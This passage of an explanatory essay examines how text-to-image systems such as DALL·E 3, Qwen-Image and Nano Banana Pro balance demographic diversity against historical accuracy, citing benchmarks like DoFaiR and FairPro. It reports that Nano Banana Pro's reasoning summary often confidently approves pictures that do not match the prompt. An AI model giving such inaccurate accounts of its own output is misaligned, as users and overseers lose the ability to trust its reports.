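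With DALL·E 3, in 2023, a language model took over the decision. The user writes to ChatGPT, which composes a longer prompt for the image model. If R is the rewriter, which may produce a different text r each time, the pictures for a prompt x follow

p(picture | x) = Σ_r P(R(x) = r) · p(picture | E(r))

Variety can now come from the rewriter as well as from the random noise. For "a doctor", R might write "a Black woman doctor" one time and "an East Asian man, a doctor" the next. For the soldier of 1943, it could write "a white man" every time. The text encoder then only has to encode a stated attribute of one person, which is the easiest case for CLIP. When to diversify is determined by the probabilities P(R(x) = r), not by the image model.

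OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that early pictures mostly showed young white women. In response, OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions so that it would specify more varied people, but only when a prompt left them unspecified. The company scored several versions of the rewriting on how well they matched the behaviour it wanted; the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the adjusted ones 64.0. Adding a second round of rewriting by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1 without changing the image model. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because the second round made the system slower and more complex.

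*Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023) includes parts of the leaked instructions. They required ChatGPT to diversify "ALL images with people" by specifying each person's descent and gender, with choices "grounded in reality". The example that followed was about occupations. The published rule has no exception for historical scenes, so ChatGPT had to infer one from the general request for realism.

Another rule in the same instructions removed cues altogether. To avoid depicting public figures, it required ChatGPT to replace "Pope" with "religious figure", "king" with "public figure" and "president" with "politician". The replacement happens before the text encoder receives the prompt, so a request for a pope and a request for an unnamed priest can both reach the encoder as "religious figure". The proof about identical encodings then applies, so no image model can distinguish the two requests.

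Rewriting can also create a binding problem that the user's prompt did not have, in which the image generator applies one person's attributes to another. In OpenAI's example, a woman plays the violin and a man plays the guitar at a concert. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt did not specify her ethnicity. The word "African" did not have this effect. If a rewriter is instructed to state the descent of every person in a scene, weak binding can therefore spoil the result even when the rewriter makes a sensible choice for each person.

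Whether ChatGPT added diversity to a prompt could depend on trivial wording. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) found that it added "diverse" to the prompt for "a group of rich people" but not for "rich people". Even with "a group of", slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety. For "a successful person", the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned no ethnicity, gender or age, but all 20 pictures showed someone who looked white, male and young. Those traits must therefore have come from the image generator and its training data.

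### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

Wan and colleagues measured how a diversity instruction affects pictures of historical events. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 600 entries about race and 156 about gender. GPT-4o proposed events from 1700 to 2024 in six parts of the world, along with the roles people played in them. It then used Wikipedia passages to label which groups took part in each role and which group was dominant. Two annotators checked 130 entries and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct. The researchers removed roles whose names revealed the answer, such as those beginning with "Female".

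They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of the faces of representative people in each role, then repeated the prompts with one of two diversity instructions. The first asked for people "from diverse racial groups", or gender groups. The second said that anyone could have the role regardless of skin colour or gender. The FairFace classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

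One measure is the accuracy already described, the share of all possible groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. The other compares the number of groups:

divergence = average of (groups shown − groups that took part) / possible groups

A positive value means the pictures show too many groups. The table gives the results for DALL·E 3 in per cent. All rows except the first are averages over the two diversity instructions.

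| Prompt | Accuracy, race | Divergence, race | Accuracy, gender | Divergence, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 5.2 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5 | 29.7 | 70.7 | 21.2 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 63.9 | 22.3 | 70.9 | 22.5 |
| The same, with facts from a language model | 63.5 | 24.1 | 79.2 | 7.1 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.0 | 14.7 | 78.4 | 4.7 |

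Wan and colleagues summarise the damage as a 181.66 per cent increase in divergence and an 11.03 per cent decrease in factual accuracy. The first figure averages a 57 per cent increase for race and a 307 per cent increase for gender, which looks so large because the starting value was only 5.2. In absolute terms, the typical picture went from 1.3 racial groups too many to 2.1, and accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for both race and gender.

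One row of the gender results is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, possibly because of a copying error. This matters little, because the other instruction gave DALL·E 3 a similar divergence (21.1, compared with 21.3 in the doubtful row).

The accuracy figures for race need care because a picture in which the classifier found no faces would score about 68 per cent, since on average only 2.3 of the seven groups took part in a role. DALL·E 3 scored less than that even without a diversity instruction, because its pictures already showed too many groups. Part of the excess may come from FairFace confusing similar groups, such as East and Southeast Asian, and part from a hidden instruction. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, reports that OpenAI's programming interface, which Wan and colleagues used, also rewrote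 prompts to add ethnicities. Their baseline may therefore already include a diversity intervention, in which case the comparison understates the damage.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, which uses a version of CLIP, lost less accuracy than DALL·E 3. Its accuracy on race fell from 63.7 to an average of 59.7 per cent, and its accuracy on gender hardly changed. If weak encoding of the historical cue were the main cause of overcorrection, one would expect the older system to lose more accuracy. It probably lost less because the instruction had less effect on its images.

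A more basic reason not to blame the encoder for these errors is that a prompt for the Founding Fathers "from diverse racial groups" contradicts itself. A system that draws a mixed group has followed the prompt's last few words. The first two rows of the table therefore show the effect of an unconditional rule written into the prompt, and can't show whether DALL·E 3 would have used the historical context if the prompt had included an instruction to do so.

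### Adding the missing facts

Wan and colleagues next passed the benchmark's prompts through a language model before sending them to DALL·E 3, which they left unchanged. When they added only an instruction to think step by step, accuracy on gender stayed at about 71 per cent. In one example, the language model's output correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, then set out a plan to change this because the prompt still included the diversity instruction. The researchers regard the approach as a failure, which is too harsh for race, where it recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the example shows that a system can produce the relevant fact and still put the diversity instruction first.

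The proposed repair, Fact-Augmented Intervention, prompts a language model for the historical distribution of race or gender and turns the answer into an instruction for the image model. One version relies on what the language model learned in training, and the other first retrieves passages from Wikipedia. With retrieval, accuracy on race rose from 56.5 to 69.0 per cent, a relative improvement of 22 per cent, and accuracy for the dominant race rose by about 10 per cent. Both measures in the table were then slightly better for race than with no diversity instruction. Without retrieval, the method corrected gender but helped less with race, presumably because it is easier to recall that an army consisted of men than which of seven racial groups served in it.

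The same retrieval procedure produced both the facts added to the prompt and the benchmark's labels, so the prompt contained something close to the correct answers. A developer who relies on an ordinary web search should therefore expect smaller gains. This overlap matters less for locating the fault. DALL·E 3 used the same encoder and image model throughout, and its pictures became more accurate once the prompt stated who took part, so both components could handle demographic information when it was given in words.

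The original prompts gave an event and a role, but they didn't specify the demographics of the people involved or that these should override the diversity instruction. Both had to be inferred, which suggests that the difficulty was more in retrieval and reasoning than in attribute binding. If anything, stating the demographics makes binding harder, because the prompt then contains more attributes to attach to people.

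The experiment doesn't show exactly where the fact went missing. DALL·E 3's encoder may not have connected the event with its participants, or the image model may have given that connection too little weight. The repair also failed to remove most of the errors. Each picture shows several faces, and the model has to turn an instruction such as "mostly white, with some Black soldiers" into the right mix, so some of the remaining errors may come from binding or counting.

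This comparison leaves out Stable Diffusion because it produced distorted faces and incoherent images from the longer prompts. Wan and colleagues suspect that it handles long text poorly. CLIP's 77-token limit would in any case cut off most of a paragraph of history. This limit of the encoder restricts the length of the explanation, but a phrase such as "all of them white men" would fit easily.

Adding a fact to the prompt can correct a single picture, but context-conditional diversity requires the right proportions across many pictures. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) looks up a target distribution for each prompt. A language model identifies the relevant concept, such as "doctor", and returns demographic proportions for a population that the user chooses, along with sources and a confidence level. The system then writes a version of the prompt for each group and samples from these versions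 in those proportions. The image model needs no further training. In the main results, the skin tones of people in various occupations moved substantially towards the targets. The same look-up should return almost only white men for the German army of 1943, but the method depends on the language model to get such figures right.

Equal shares can also be wrong in the opposite direction from the Gemini cases. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives the example of a historical group of programmers who were all women. A generator adjusted for fairness drew equal numbers of men and women, so an intervention meant to help women underrepresented them.

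### Language models as encoders

Rewriting leaves the text encoder as it is and gives it an easier prompt. Developers have also replaced the encoder itself with a language model, as in FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. Such a model may have learned who served in the German army in 1943, but that knowledge reaches the image less directly than it would from a rewriter, which only has to produce the words "white men". An encoder has to represent the fact in its vectors, and the image model has to have learned what those vectors mean. Stable Diffusion 3 put more modern objects into historical scenes than SDXL did, even though T5 gave it a stronger encoder.

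*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) compared four systems that use language models as encoders (FLUX.2, Qwen-Image, SANA1.5 and OmniGen2) with two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Park, An and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts. The simplest prompts named only an occupation, and others added a demographic attribute, an activity or a long description. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the pictures were from an equal split between groups for each attribute the prompt left open.

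The systems with language models followed the prompts more closely, but their pictures were less diverse at every level of complexity. Qwen-Image had the highest bias score. For example, it often produced white women with blonde hair for "a female civil engineer". Better encoders evidently do not bring diversity by themselves. It is harder to say whether they reduce it, because the two groups of systems also differ in their image models and training data. The comparison also can't show whether the newer systems respond better to context, because none of the prompt types was built around a date or a historical role, and a score based on equal shares would count a system as biased even when it correctly narrowed the range of people to fit the context.

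A second set of experiments is more informative because it changed only the text given to the encoder. These language models receive a system prompt, a fixed instruction to describe the user's request in detail, and the image model conditions on vectors that depend on both the instruction and the request. Removing the system prompt weakened the association between occupations and gender in the vectors. When the researchers had the language model turn its vectors for neutral prompts back into text, the text often mentioned gender, and its demographic attributes matched those in the pictures 64 per cent of the time.

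They then tried several instructions on the occupation prompts, with the following bias scores:

| Instruction to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| One fairness instruction for every prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten, default system prompt kept | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Fairness instruction written for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

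The last row is their own method, FairPro. The language model looks for stereotypes that the prompt might trigger, then writes a system prompt to counter them while keeping whatever the user specified. If the user asks for a male art teacher, for example, he stays male, but his ethnicity and age may vary. The image model and the encoder's weights are the same in every row, so the improvement comes from a better instruction. The improvement is modest for Qwen-Image and larger for SANA1.5, but SANA1.5's pictures also matched the prompts slightly less well, with a CLIP similarity of 0.262 compared with 0.275.

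A fixed fairness instruction made both systems slightly more biased, but in DALL·E 3 a fixed instruction produced too many groups, so the effect evidently depends on the system. An instruction adapted to the prompt worked better, but FairPro's examples involve attributes that the user stated, such as "male" in "a male art teacher". These are much easier to preserve than attributes that have to be inferred from "1943".

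The image model must also be able to use a richer encoding, as FLUX.2's does to some extent. Spingarn and colleagues suggest that developers could replace large encoders with simpler ones that record only words and their positions. Those may be adequate for prompts about coloured cubes, but the image model would then have to supply all of the system's knowledge about the Founding Fathers.

### The systems of late 2026

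In the leading products, it has become hard for outsiders to distinguish the rewriter, the encoder and the image model. Google now describes image generation as a native ability of Gemini, under the name Nano Banana. *Banana100* (2026) notes that Nano Banana Pro produces a reasoning trace along with each picture and shows users a summary of it. The last parts of the summary check the picture against the prompt. This check rarely leads to a second attempt, and more often it confidently approves a picture that does not match the prompt at all. If such a system draws the wrong soldiers, an outsider can no longer tell whether the encoder, the reasoning or the image model caused the error.

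These systems do better on tests of world knowledge. WISE tests whether a generator can apply facts that the prompt doesn't spell out. Qwen-Image scored 0.61 out of 1 on it and GPT-4o scored 0.80, according to *Generation Navigator* (2026). Nano Banana Pro scored 0.87 in *ToolArtist* (2026). Generation Navigator itself, an agent that steers an image generator over several steps, scored 0.90. Qwen-Image's encoder is a capable language model, so its lower score suggests that knowledge in the encoder does not necessarily appear in the picture. Differences in training data and the image models could also explain part of the gap.

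The results are much weaker when a picture must show many details of a culture correctly. WorldGenBench-Humanities checks each picture against a list that may include clothing, local architecture and tools from the region. Nano Banana Pro scored only 24 to 31 out of 100 across the parts of this test. *KnowVis* (2026) rates the knowledge in a picture separately from its visual quality. Its examples include an attractive picture with critical factual errors, so a convincing uniform is weak evidence that a system has accurate information about who wore it.

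*GenOlympiad* (2026) tests different prompt rewriters with the same image model, GPT-Image-2.5. A specialised rewriter with 32 billion parameters barely improved the overall results, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger language model, raised the strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. The best closed system without this help, Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9. The gain was largest for prompts that require a calculation and for text in the picture, and very small for spatial relations. Like the added facts in DoFaiR, this suggests that an image model can often draw the right answer once another model has worked it out. The small spatial gain points to errors in the drawing itself, which rewording will not remove.

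These knowledge tests all judge pictures individually, so a system could do well on them and still show the same mix of soldiers for 1943 and 2023, as long as each picture looked plausible. The demographic studies of 2026 look at many pictures per prompt, but they test different cues. The old imbalances persist on open prompts. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) examined neutral faces from eight Western and Chinese generators. All eight produced a racial mix far from that of the world's population, and only two produced roughly equal numbers of men and women.

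*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) comes closer to a test of context. Its prompts describe a person by surname, place or occupation, each of which makes some racial groups more likely than others in the United States. The study generated 100 pictures per prompt and compared their racial mix p with the census figures q, using the total variation distance:

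TVD = ½ Σ_r |p_r − q_r|

where r runs over the racial groups. The result is the share of pictures that would need a different race to match the census. It averaged 0.310 for FLUX.1 Schnell and 0.312 for Google's newer Imagen-4 Fast, and was higher for a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Prompts that named a place were the furthest off. Both FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use T5 and CLIP, so the gap between them probably has more to do with their image models and training data than with the strength of their encoders.

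The share of Black people in Imagen-4 Fast's images was closest to the census figure where that figure is low, as for people with the surname Chen or information systems managers. It fell short for every prompt where the census figure is above 5 per cent, and the largest gaps were for surnames and places where the figure exceeds 40 per cent. A generator that seldom drew Black people, whatever the prompt, would produce the same pattern, so accuracy on prompts like "Chen" is not enough to show that the surname determined who appeared. The share would also have to rise for surnames and places where the census figure is high.
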